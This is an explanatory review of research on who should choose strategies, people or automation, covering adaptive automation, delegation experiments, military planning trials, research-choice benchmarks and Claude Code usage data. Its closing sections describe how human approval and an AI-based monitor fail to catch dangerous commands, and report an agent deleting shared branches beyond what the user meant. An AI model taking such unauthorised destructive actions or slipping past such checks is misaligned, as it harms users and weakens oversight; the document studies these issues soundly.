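The analysis group's results also showed a weakness in the trigger, which was based on the assumption that help would improve students' gauge scores. The group's list of aircraft took so much attention that students did worse on the gauge with it than without it. The trigger seldom switched the list on, and once it was on, the students' gauge scores were unlikely to recover enough to switch it off. A dispatcher could get stuck in the same way if software responded to overload by opening another screen of comparisons. *What to Automate*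 (2013) reports a similar contrast in the remote control of vehicles, where adaptive automation lowered the workload of people who received spoken or other audible alerts but raised it for those whose driving it automated.

In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) used the same kind of task to vary who had the final say. Forty participants did one trial in which the computer suggested each change and another in which it imposed them. While the automation was on, they performed better if the computer had suggested it. Knowing that a change was coming may have helped them. They could also reject suggestions that came at a bad time, and if they did, they had partly chosen when the automation ran.

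Clamann had expected suggestions to work badly for analysis and decisions, because answering them adds to work that is already demanding. The experiment gave no evidence of this, but it had so few people for each kind of automation that it could easily have missed the effect. The result favours a computer that asks first. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo similarly recommend starting with systems that ask permission or allow an override, and reserving imposed changes for specific emergencies in which the crew's safety is at stake.

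### Adaptive and adaptable automation compared

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment for the US Air Force that directly compared computer and human control of the level of automation. Participants supervised several simulated unmanned aircraft and analysed images from them. In some trials, the computer changed the level of automation for the image task based on the participant's performance. In others, the same participants could change it themselves at any time.

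When the participants were in charge, they were slightly better at noticing changes on the screen, which was a separate task, and slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that managing the automation kept people alert but took time. For a dispatcher, noticing a fixture list might justify slightly slower routing, but differences this small in one experiment aren't enough to tell.

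Participants also chose very different levels. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, at which the computer acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted people chose a level at which it waited for their consent. If an ambulance service left this setting to its staff, whether the computer needed consent before acting might therefore change from shift to shift.

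The adaptive automation in these trials had done better than a fixed level in earlier experiments, but the computer's timing may not have been the reason. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared a group whose automation level depended on their performance with a group whose level changed as time passed. The two groups performed about equally well, so perhaps any change helps by renewing people's attention. However, the level changed more often in the performance-based group, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Ruff and colleagues recommend pairing participants so that both members of a pair get the same changes.

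An early version of the rule also raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it, because people tended to score better with more automation and so seldom met the condition for getting work back. If left unchanged, such a rule gradually takes work away from people while their scores look excellent. The researchers changed the thresholds so that the level would fall more easily, and participants then spent more time at lower levels.

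Experiments on software menus also give some support to letting people make the changes. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) reviews work by Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere, who found that menus were faster to use when users rearranged them than when the software did, and that most people preferred the menus they could rearrange. They later found that automatic changes become more useful when items are harder to reach. But menu users can take their time, and a wrong guess delays them by a second or two.

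### Calling a play

Adaptable automation is more useful if the person can hand over a whole strategy at once instead of adjusting the level of automation for every task. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes such interfaces as letting a person instruct automation as a supervisor instructs a subordinate, in a common language and whenever the person chooses. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman called their version Playbook, after the book of named plays that a sports team learns.

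In 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple form of delegation with a simulated game of capture the flag. One person led up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. If the other team stayed back to guard its flag, the person could call an attacking play, and the software would work out where each robot should go. If one robot ran into trouble, the person could take over and steer it point by point.

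People won more often and finished sooner with this kind of interface when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. They did best when they could use both plays and manual steering, though this slightly increased their workload. In a further experiment, the most flexible interfaces had an advantage with four robots but not with eight. Two years later, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo still called the evidence preliminary and wanted to know whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress.

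The US Air Force developed the idea in an interface called FLEX-IT, with control modes ranging from stick and throttle to plays that the pilot calls by voice. Ruff and Calhoun report that nineteen drone operators rated it favourably. In an intermediate mode, the pilot used the stick to draw the aircraft's path for the near future, which usually took less than a minute. The researchers estimated that this would need 90% less attention than flying the path by hand. These ratings and timings do not show whether pilots chose better plans.

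Plays leave selection to the person only if the person picks the play. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) uses "play delegation" for a level at which the person sets goals and constraints, the automation picks the play, and the person has a limited time to veto it. A buyer who asked for a system with plays could therefore get one in which either the person or the automation picks. Whoever writes the plays also limits the choice. The ambulance service's playbook might include "two separate areas" but not "send two ambulances across before the traffic builds", and the dispatcher would then have to give that second order crew by crew.

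### Adjusting what the algorithm optimises

A person can also influence the strategy by changing how the computer judges its plans. Andrew Clare, Mary Cummings and colleagues studied this at MIT, using a simulation where one operator supervised several unmanned vehicles that searched an area and tracked what they found. An algorithm scheduled the vehicles by scoring possible plans against a set of objectives, and the operator could change which objectives counted.

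Suppose, with invented figures, that one schedule covers 80% of the unsearched area and tracks 50% of the known targets, while another covers 50% and tracks 90%. If both objectives count equally, the schedules score 65% and 70%, so the algorithm proposes the second. An operator who has heard that new targets are arriving can tell it to count only the area covered. It then proposes the first schedule, which scores 80% against 50%. The operator has changed the strategy without planning any vehicle's route.

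Clare, Cummings and colleagues compared a fixed set of objectives with two versions that the operator could adjust. With one, the operator could pick a single objective, and with the other, any combination with equal weights. Operators who could combine objectives were more confident, had better situation awareness and more spare attention, and made fewer adjustments than those limited to one objective. The vehicles' results on the mission did not differ significantly, so the gain was in engagement, with no sign that the plans were better.

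How often the software prompts people for a decision also affects performance. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had the software prompt operators more often to consider a new schedule. Rapid replanning could overload the operators and make the whole system perform worse. Operators did particularly badly when they ignored the prompts and replanned at their own pace.

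Adjusting the objectives corrects wrong priorities but can't supply missing facts. The dispatcher can't account for the football match by changing the weight on response times, but can by ordering the software to avoid the northern bridge until seven o'clock. People may also misjudge what an adjustment will do, as the pilots did when they asked for no turbulence and no rain and got a route between two severe storms.

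### Who knows when to delegate?

Whoever divides the work needs to know which cases the person and the machine are each likely to get wrong. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested people and an AI in this role. They recruited 449 online workers to classify 100 pictures, choosing for each one from ten categories, such as breeds of dog. The AI was a mid-2010s image classifier, far weaker than current systems.

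One group worked alone. Another could pass any picture to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer. A third group classified every picture, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI had passed this group only the pictures where its confidence in its own answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Who classified the pictures | Correct |
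|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87% |
| Best possible division, knowing the answers | 90% |

People who could delegate pictures to the AI showed no statistically significant improvement over people working alone, and they did worse than if they had delegated every picture. When the AI could delegate to people, it achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement, even though its partners were less accurate than it was. Only three of its 146 partners would have brought the pair's score below the AI's score alone.

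Fügener and colleagues concluded that people delegated poorly because they lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they know. Among easy pictures, people delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. But among pictures that fewer than 70% of people could classify, they delegated the hardest no more often than the rest. Dislike of the AI doesn't explain the poor delegation.

A second experiment, with 453 participants, tested whether people just needed a better strategy for delegating. Everyone rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate to the AI unless they were completely certain, and enforced this rule automatically for another. Advice raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and enforcement raised it by 2.7 points, which was barely significant. Neither group did significantly better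 than the AI alone.

People did have some metaknowledge. In the group without advice, those who kept a picture were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest. No rule based on their own certainty could catch the remaining errors, about one in eight, on pictures they felt sure of. The rule may also have been weak because it relied on the AI's average accuracy, and the AI may have done worse than average on the pictures that people found hard.

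The AI's success also depended on favourable conditions. It had trained on pictures from the same collection, and its average confidence matched its accuracy, at about 77%. The dispatcher's software could be just as well calibrated on ordinary Saturdays and still be confidently wrong about the northern bridge. Because the AI's delegation was a calculation, nobody had to spend an hour looking only at the pictures it couldn't identify. People doing that job would lose the practice on easy cases that Bainbridge thought they needed.

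Newer AI systems can delegate selectively, at least when they are given the relevant facts. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the model either moved its own figure or gave the turn to the person. Three models that were good at mazes almost always moved their own figure when the person had no shorter route. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they gave away the first turn in 78% to 83% of games. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, gave turns away largely regardless of who was closer.

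The models delegated execution more readily than strategy. Whenever a model gave away the first turn, it also recommended a direction, which the person was free to ignore. That made sense in the maze, because the model had the whole map and the person saw only the area around their own figure. The map also showed who was closer, so the model did not have to judge its own chance of being wrong. The four human players were among the paper's authors and may not have played as strangers would. The results are less reassuring when a model must judge its own knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports that in a question-answering game, models sometimes made a delegation decision that contradicted the reasoning they had just given for it.

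Experts who can watch an AI at work delegate better than the online workers did. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents. An agent could answer before its teammates, and a wrong answer lost points and shut the team out of that question. The teams could "mute" an agent for the rest of a game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and these teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them.

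Their timing was poor, though. Teams muted an agent too late in 73% of cases, when it might already have lost them points. In another 18% they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of 20. Recent accuracy influenced the decision most, which may explain why these players did better than the picture sorters, who got no feedback and had to judge each picture separately. Judging whether an AI is good enough for the next ten questions may be easier than judging whether it is right about a single one, and a dispatcher choosing a plan for a closed bridge has to make the second, harder kind of judgement.

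### The cost of switching

People often want to keep some control even over an AI they trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to check the AI's work in 59% of 392 trials, to reject its help in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they reported high trust, they kept control 79% of the time. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge how much work an AI should do separately from who should make the important decisions, much as designers separate execution from selection.

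In *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026), 25 learners compared designs for a study chatbot. 44% preferred a design that suggested changes and left the final decision to them, 32% preferred automatic changes, and 24% wanted to make all the changes themselves. The learners were reacting to prototypes, so this is evidence of what they liked, not of how well the designs would work. The preference for suggestions is consistent with Clamann's experiment, in which people performed better when the computer suggested a change.

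An unexpected handover is more dangerous when the computer gives a task back than when it takes one. Drivers of partly automated cars in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) described the system switching itself off in heavy traffic on a six-lane road, or at a sharp bend on a country road because it could not see round the corner. Other drivers found the handovers predictable. A sudden handover also makes it unclear who is responsible, because the car chooses the moment when the driver is formally back in charge.

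Even without surprises, people can lose track of who is doing what. In another Air Force experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants assigned new jobs to unmanned aircraft and then planned their routes. They finished both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one had a high level and the other a low one. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up that gave participants more work. The researchers attributed it partly to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Finely adjusting automation to balance someone's workload could therefore do more harm than good.

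This conflicts with what four naval experts wanted when van Tuijn and colleagues showed them designs for controlling a fleet of uncrewed boats. The experts preferred different levels of automation for different parts of a decision. The software would do most of the observing and interpreting, and would offer ranked actions for a person to choose from. Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion among the disadvantages of this arrangement. To reduce it, they propose that crews configure the modes before the mission, that the display show which mode applies to each action, and that safety-critical actions always require human approval.

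This kind of lock avoids both the surprise and the extra decision. But someone has to mark the critical actions in advance, which is hard when an action is critical only on some days. Sending ambulances over the northern bridge, for example, is routine on Saturdays without a match.

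## Direct comparisons of human and computer choices

A test needs scores for people alone, the computer alone and the two together to show whether the computer chooses better than a person and whether the person improves on its choices. Many well-known tests leave out one of these scores.

### Battle plans in the DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of planning trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with plans that military staff made without the tools.

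At DASH 3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, staff from the US, Canada and the UK worked alongside software tools from six companies and one Air Force team. They had to produce courses of action, the military term for strategies, for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a navy ship that had lost power. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley (2026) reports that the software took under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action met that standard.

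The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Henley's article does not define the standard, name the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) takes the standard to mean roughly that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available. That is a minimum requirement for a strategy. On a Saturday without a football match, all three of the ambulance dispatcher's plans would meet it, and the dispatcher would still have to pick one. DASH 3 therefore tested option generation, and its figures provide little evidence about selection.

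The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. Suppose seven equally good teams each wrote 20 plans, and every plan had a 70% chance of being viable. The best team would typically score about 83% through luck alone. Luck can't explain a gap as wide as the one in DASH 3, but a buyer who picked one of the tools at random should expect a score below 97%. Henley gives no score for the typical tool or for the best human crew.

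Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, described other differences in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The staff had an hour to solve problems that combined air, space, sea and electronic warfare, although most had trained for air operations. One planner had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best system had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

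Some of this would carry over to a real headquarters, where software would still retain all 20 pages. But staff who knew their own network would probably produce more viable plans than these participants did, and a real emergency may not leave time to clean up the spreadsheets. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for developing a plan that units can carry out.

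### Why an earlier trial looked worse

A few months before the DASH 3 results came out, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gave a less flattering account of DASH 2, an Air Force test held in July. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the test, said that the software's plans weren't all viable. Its errors were subtle, and a reviewer could easily miss them. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

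| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan a course of action |
| Speed of staff | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Speed of software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality of staff's plans | About the same as the software's | 48% viable |
| Quality of software's plans | 70% valid for one algorithm | 97% viable for the best system |

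The Department of War's official account of DASH 2, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, rates the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. This is compatible with the general's statement if the staff made mistakes too. The account also estimates that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

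People and software were about equal in July, but the best software was far ahead in September. The tools may have improved, since many of the same companies took part in both trials. But the task was also different, the people were working outside their training, one company had prepared its data thoroughly, and the Air Force reported the best system's score. The 97% is also not evidence that the software had learned to allow for cloud. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand.

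The speed of the software is less open to doubt, but it produces more solutions than a person can realistically check. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The general wanted a human to confirm that every plan was viable. That is realistic for ten plans, but a person who took one minute to check each solution would need 100 hours to get through one company's output. In practice the software would have to shortlist the solutions, so it would take over part of the selection as well as generating the options.

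Staff in DASH 3 treated the software's plans as unfinished. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of them as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Corrections might have made the plans better than either the software's or the staff's own, or might have spoiled some good ones. Neither official account gives a score for corrected plans, so the trials don't show whether adding a person helps.

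### Choosing experiments

Researchers also choose strategies when they decide which project is worth their time and then which experiment to run next. Two benchmarks from 2026 compared AI models with experts at these choices, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well human experts and AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight problems in AI research, such as training a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. An expert or a model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the expert or model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Because the same coding agent did the programming for both experts and models, the scores mostly reflect how well they chose.

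The benchmark measures efficiency by the computing time needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took them 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient, but how much more is uncertain.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's average result on each problem with the best human attempt. This is the reverse of the DASH 3 comparison, and it makes the model's lead more convincing. The 24 experts had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and were paid to read up on the field beforehand. An expert's attempt cost about $9,100 on average, compared with $282 for the model's.

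The experts still did some things better. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. None of the final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, from people or models, contained a fundamentally new method.

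### Choosing projects

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how AI models choose between research projects. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of these proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For each pair, an AI model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

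Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 paper, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. No other model did clearly better than chance. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the preferences with scores from other researchers who had discussed the same proposals separately. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time.

The human figure depends heavily on the discussions and on the choice of clear-cut pairs. Before either step, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The models had no such discussion. A commenter also estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is very little time for a decision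 about several months of work.

The models did poorly partly because they often judged a proposal by how well it answered its question, such as how to anticipate a new kind of attack. They and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% use the same scoring, it got only about four right of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

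### Why both results can be right

In TasteVal, every choice leads to a measured result, so a model that picks a poor experiment receives that result and can try something else. In TASTE, the model chooses once and nobody carries out either project. A model could be good at working towards a score but poor at predicting which project will matter.

Jaffe and Sherburn found some evidence that access to the score matters. On four of their problems, they hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 and stopped reporting its results. The model's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score visible, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have outperformed the model under the same conditions.

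TasteVal scores choices against test results, while TASTE scores them against other people's opinions, so on TASTE a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Better judgement is unlikely to explain the low scores so far, because some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

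Two other papers also find weaknesses in how models plan and judge research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified the directions a field was taking, but rarely the concrete approaches its researchers went on to use. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind human work on expected success. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges agreed less with a human panel's ranking of proposals than individual human reviewers did, although the model that agreed most, GPT-4.1, is old. Both comparisons use human choices or opinions as the standard, so they share TASTE's main weakness.

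An ambulance service makes both kinds of choice. Software that decides where crews wait between calls can learn from thousands of response times. For the closed bridge, it has only one outcome to learn from, because the other two plans are never tried. Evidence that the software places crews very well would therefore be weak evidence that it should choose the plan for the bridge.

### Does adding a person help?

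Experiments that score people, AI and the two together can answer this directly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 of them from between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured the benefit of working together with Hedges' g:

g = J × (T − B) / s

- T is the average score of people and AI together.
- B is the average score of whichever did better alone.
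- s is the standard deviation of the scores, which shows how widely they vary.
- J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1.

A g of zero means that the combination did as well as the better of the person and the AI working alone. The average was −0.23, so on average the better one did best alone. The combination still did better than people alone, with a g of +0.64, a fairly large improvement. A hospital that tested doctors with and without AI would see this gain, but might not discover that the AI did better without the doctors.

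The average hides two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that gave people the same kind of advice on different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
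|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people who struggled to spot fake reviews could not reliably tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, much like the picture sorters who delegated badly.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain, possibly due to chance, when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). Selecting a strategy resembles the first kind of task, and generating options resembles the second. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the evidence is mainly about that arrangement.

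Most of those experiments used AI from before ChatGPT, but the same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that people with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Earlier there were signs that the loss might be fading, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

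The newer analysis covers 420 papers, but the comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it doesn't cover the newest models. The loss persists, but the confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that it has grown.

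*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even when the AI was weaker than a typical person. It uses "synergy" to mean a gain over people working alone, which both meta-analyses also found. People gained even on problems that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone, so a service that picked its best dispatcher to supervise the software might pick the wrong person.

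### Reviewing a stronger chooser

People who check a computer's choices can correct some bad ones, but they can also replace good ones with bad ones. If the computer alone was right about 73 of 100 hotel reviews, and people working with it were right about 69, they must have changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For example, they could have corrected nine of the computer's 27 wrong answers and spoiled 13 of its 73 right ones.

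In general, suppose the computer is right in a share A of cases. The reviewer corrects a share w of its wrong choices and spoils a share r of its right ones. Reviewing improves the results only if (1 − A) × w is greater than A × r, which means that

w / r > A / (1 − A)

When the computer is 73% accurate, a reviewer improves the results only if they correct its wrong choices at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. The people identifying birds did this, but those reading hotel reviews did not. The required ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and 32 at 97%. A more accurate computer therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling right choices from wrong ones, even if its accuracy doesn't make the reviewer less alert.

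This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, as the meta-analyses do. If the computer's remaining errors are worse than the ones the reviewer introduces, the required ratio falls, as in the expected-cost model. For a computer that is right 97% of the time, the required ratio is only 3.2 if missing an error does ten times as much harm as changing a correct choice to a wrong one. A review that lowers average accuracy could therefore still be worthwhile if it prevents disasters, but few of these experiments included disasters.

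*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies also overlooked ways to help people become better reviewers, such as telling them how their decisions had turned out. People and AI together did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative.

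Another approach is to combine human and computer choices, so that neither side has the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which combining answers from people and AI systems gave better results than either alone. People and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Strategies are harder to combine than diagnoses, because two plans for routing a fleet can't be averaged. But the dispatcher and the software could each choose a plan before seeing the other's, and the dispatcher could look closely only when they disagreed.

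Another option is to assign people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this, which was too few to show a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better combined results, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. TasteVal suggests one division that researchers could try, in which the model chooses the experiments and a person requires any that show a small improvement to be repeated. The person would then check for a known weakness without having to choose every experiment again.

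For now, the evidence favours people for choosing between research projects and the best models for choosing experiments to improve a clear score. If that is right, a person who picks from a model's project proposals should improve the result, while a person who overrules its experiments may well make things worse. Anthropic makes a related argument for automating safety research on problems with an objective benchmark, where the benchmark rather than a fallible person determines whether a method works. Choosing projects has no such benchmark. If models eventually become better than researchers at choosing projects, a test that scores them by researchers' preferences will count some of their improvement as error.

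## Records of deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would generate the options and who would choose. People who use commercial products can divide that work themselves, often for months and on projects that matter to them. Company records show how often these people choose, approve or object, but seldom whether those decisions were right.

### Who decides what in Claude Code

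Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a form of adaptable automation. It reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studies about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic had an AI model read each session's transcript, list the meaningful decisions, sort them into planning and execution, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

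Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This doesn't show that people choose the strategy, because the planning category includes both goals and strategies. Suppose a session contains ten planning decisions, of which five concern what the user wants, two concern what counts as finished and three concern the approach. A user who makes the first seven and leaves the approach to Claude makes 70% of the planning decisions, which is exactly the average. The execution category also includes the choice of programming language, which can shape a project for years.

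The study also counted how many actions Claude took between messages from the user. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to about ten actions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Users who hand over the planning therefore have fewer chances to notice a bad plan. But the longer turns may be why Claude makes more of the planning decisions, since a long task gives it more of them to make before the user returns.

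### Expertise and success

The classifier also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never written a program can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules the program must enforce.

| How the session ended | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
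|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

A session counted as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. The percentages compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users in the same broad type of job. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation made less difference. People in software jobs had verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. Knowing the problem seems to matter more than being a programmer, which makes sense if the user's main job is to decide what to do.

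An expert's message also set off more actions than a novice's, about 12 compared with about five. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work, however. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale added 9% more actions. At that rate, the four steps from novice to expert would add about 41%, compared with the raw gap of 140%.

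The link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because the classifier judged both from the same transcript. A session that goes badly gives Claude more reasons to correct the user, which lowers the user's expertise rating. The classifier also has more evidence of success when a user says "that works" than when a user stays silent. Anthropic suggests this partly explains why managers had the highest rate of verified success.

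A transcript also leaves out much of the decision-making. Users may have settled on an approach in an earlier meeting, or accepted Claude's plan without reading it. Claude may have passed over an approach without mentioning it, and a classifier that lists only the decisions in the transcript will not count that choice. The transcript also does not show whether anyone later used the code.

Anthropic checked the classifiers against automatic records and found code changes in over 90% of the sessions the classifiers had labelled as writing or modifying code. But those records cannot show whose idea a change was. The study also left out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, so the 70% figure does not cover them.

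### Approving plans and approving commands

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. It could also present a whole plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the plans but only 3% of the individual permission requests.

Even careful users would approve nearly all requests, since most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Other evidence suggests that they saw the requests as an obstacle. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

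Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. "Auto mode", in which an AI model reviews Claude's actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

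Anthropic's totals allow a fuller comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. A person who reviewed everything the check let through would therefore have added very little, at least with these testers. That 5% catch rate is far below the rates that made a supervisor worthwhile in the earlier cost model, and below the 57% of students in the life-support experiment who, after an explicit warning, caught the computer's first wrong diagnosis.

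The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. The automated check performed the same throughout. The decline fits with approving becoming a habit, but unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, the people who reached 50 requests may just have been the fastest clickers.

### How far the test supports removing the requests

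Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them. Developers may be more careful with their own work, and they know things about it that a stranger does not.

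The dangerous command was also easier to recognise than many real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's own staff, in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and Claude tried to delete copies on a shared server as well. Such an action looks like a reasonable step towards what the user wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The person who gave the instruction can better judge whether they agreed, if they read the request for approval.

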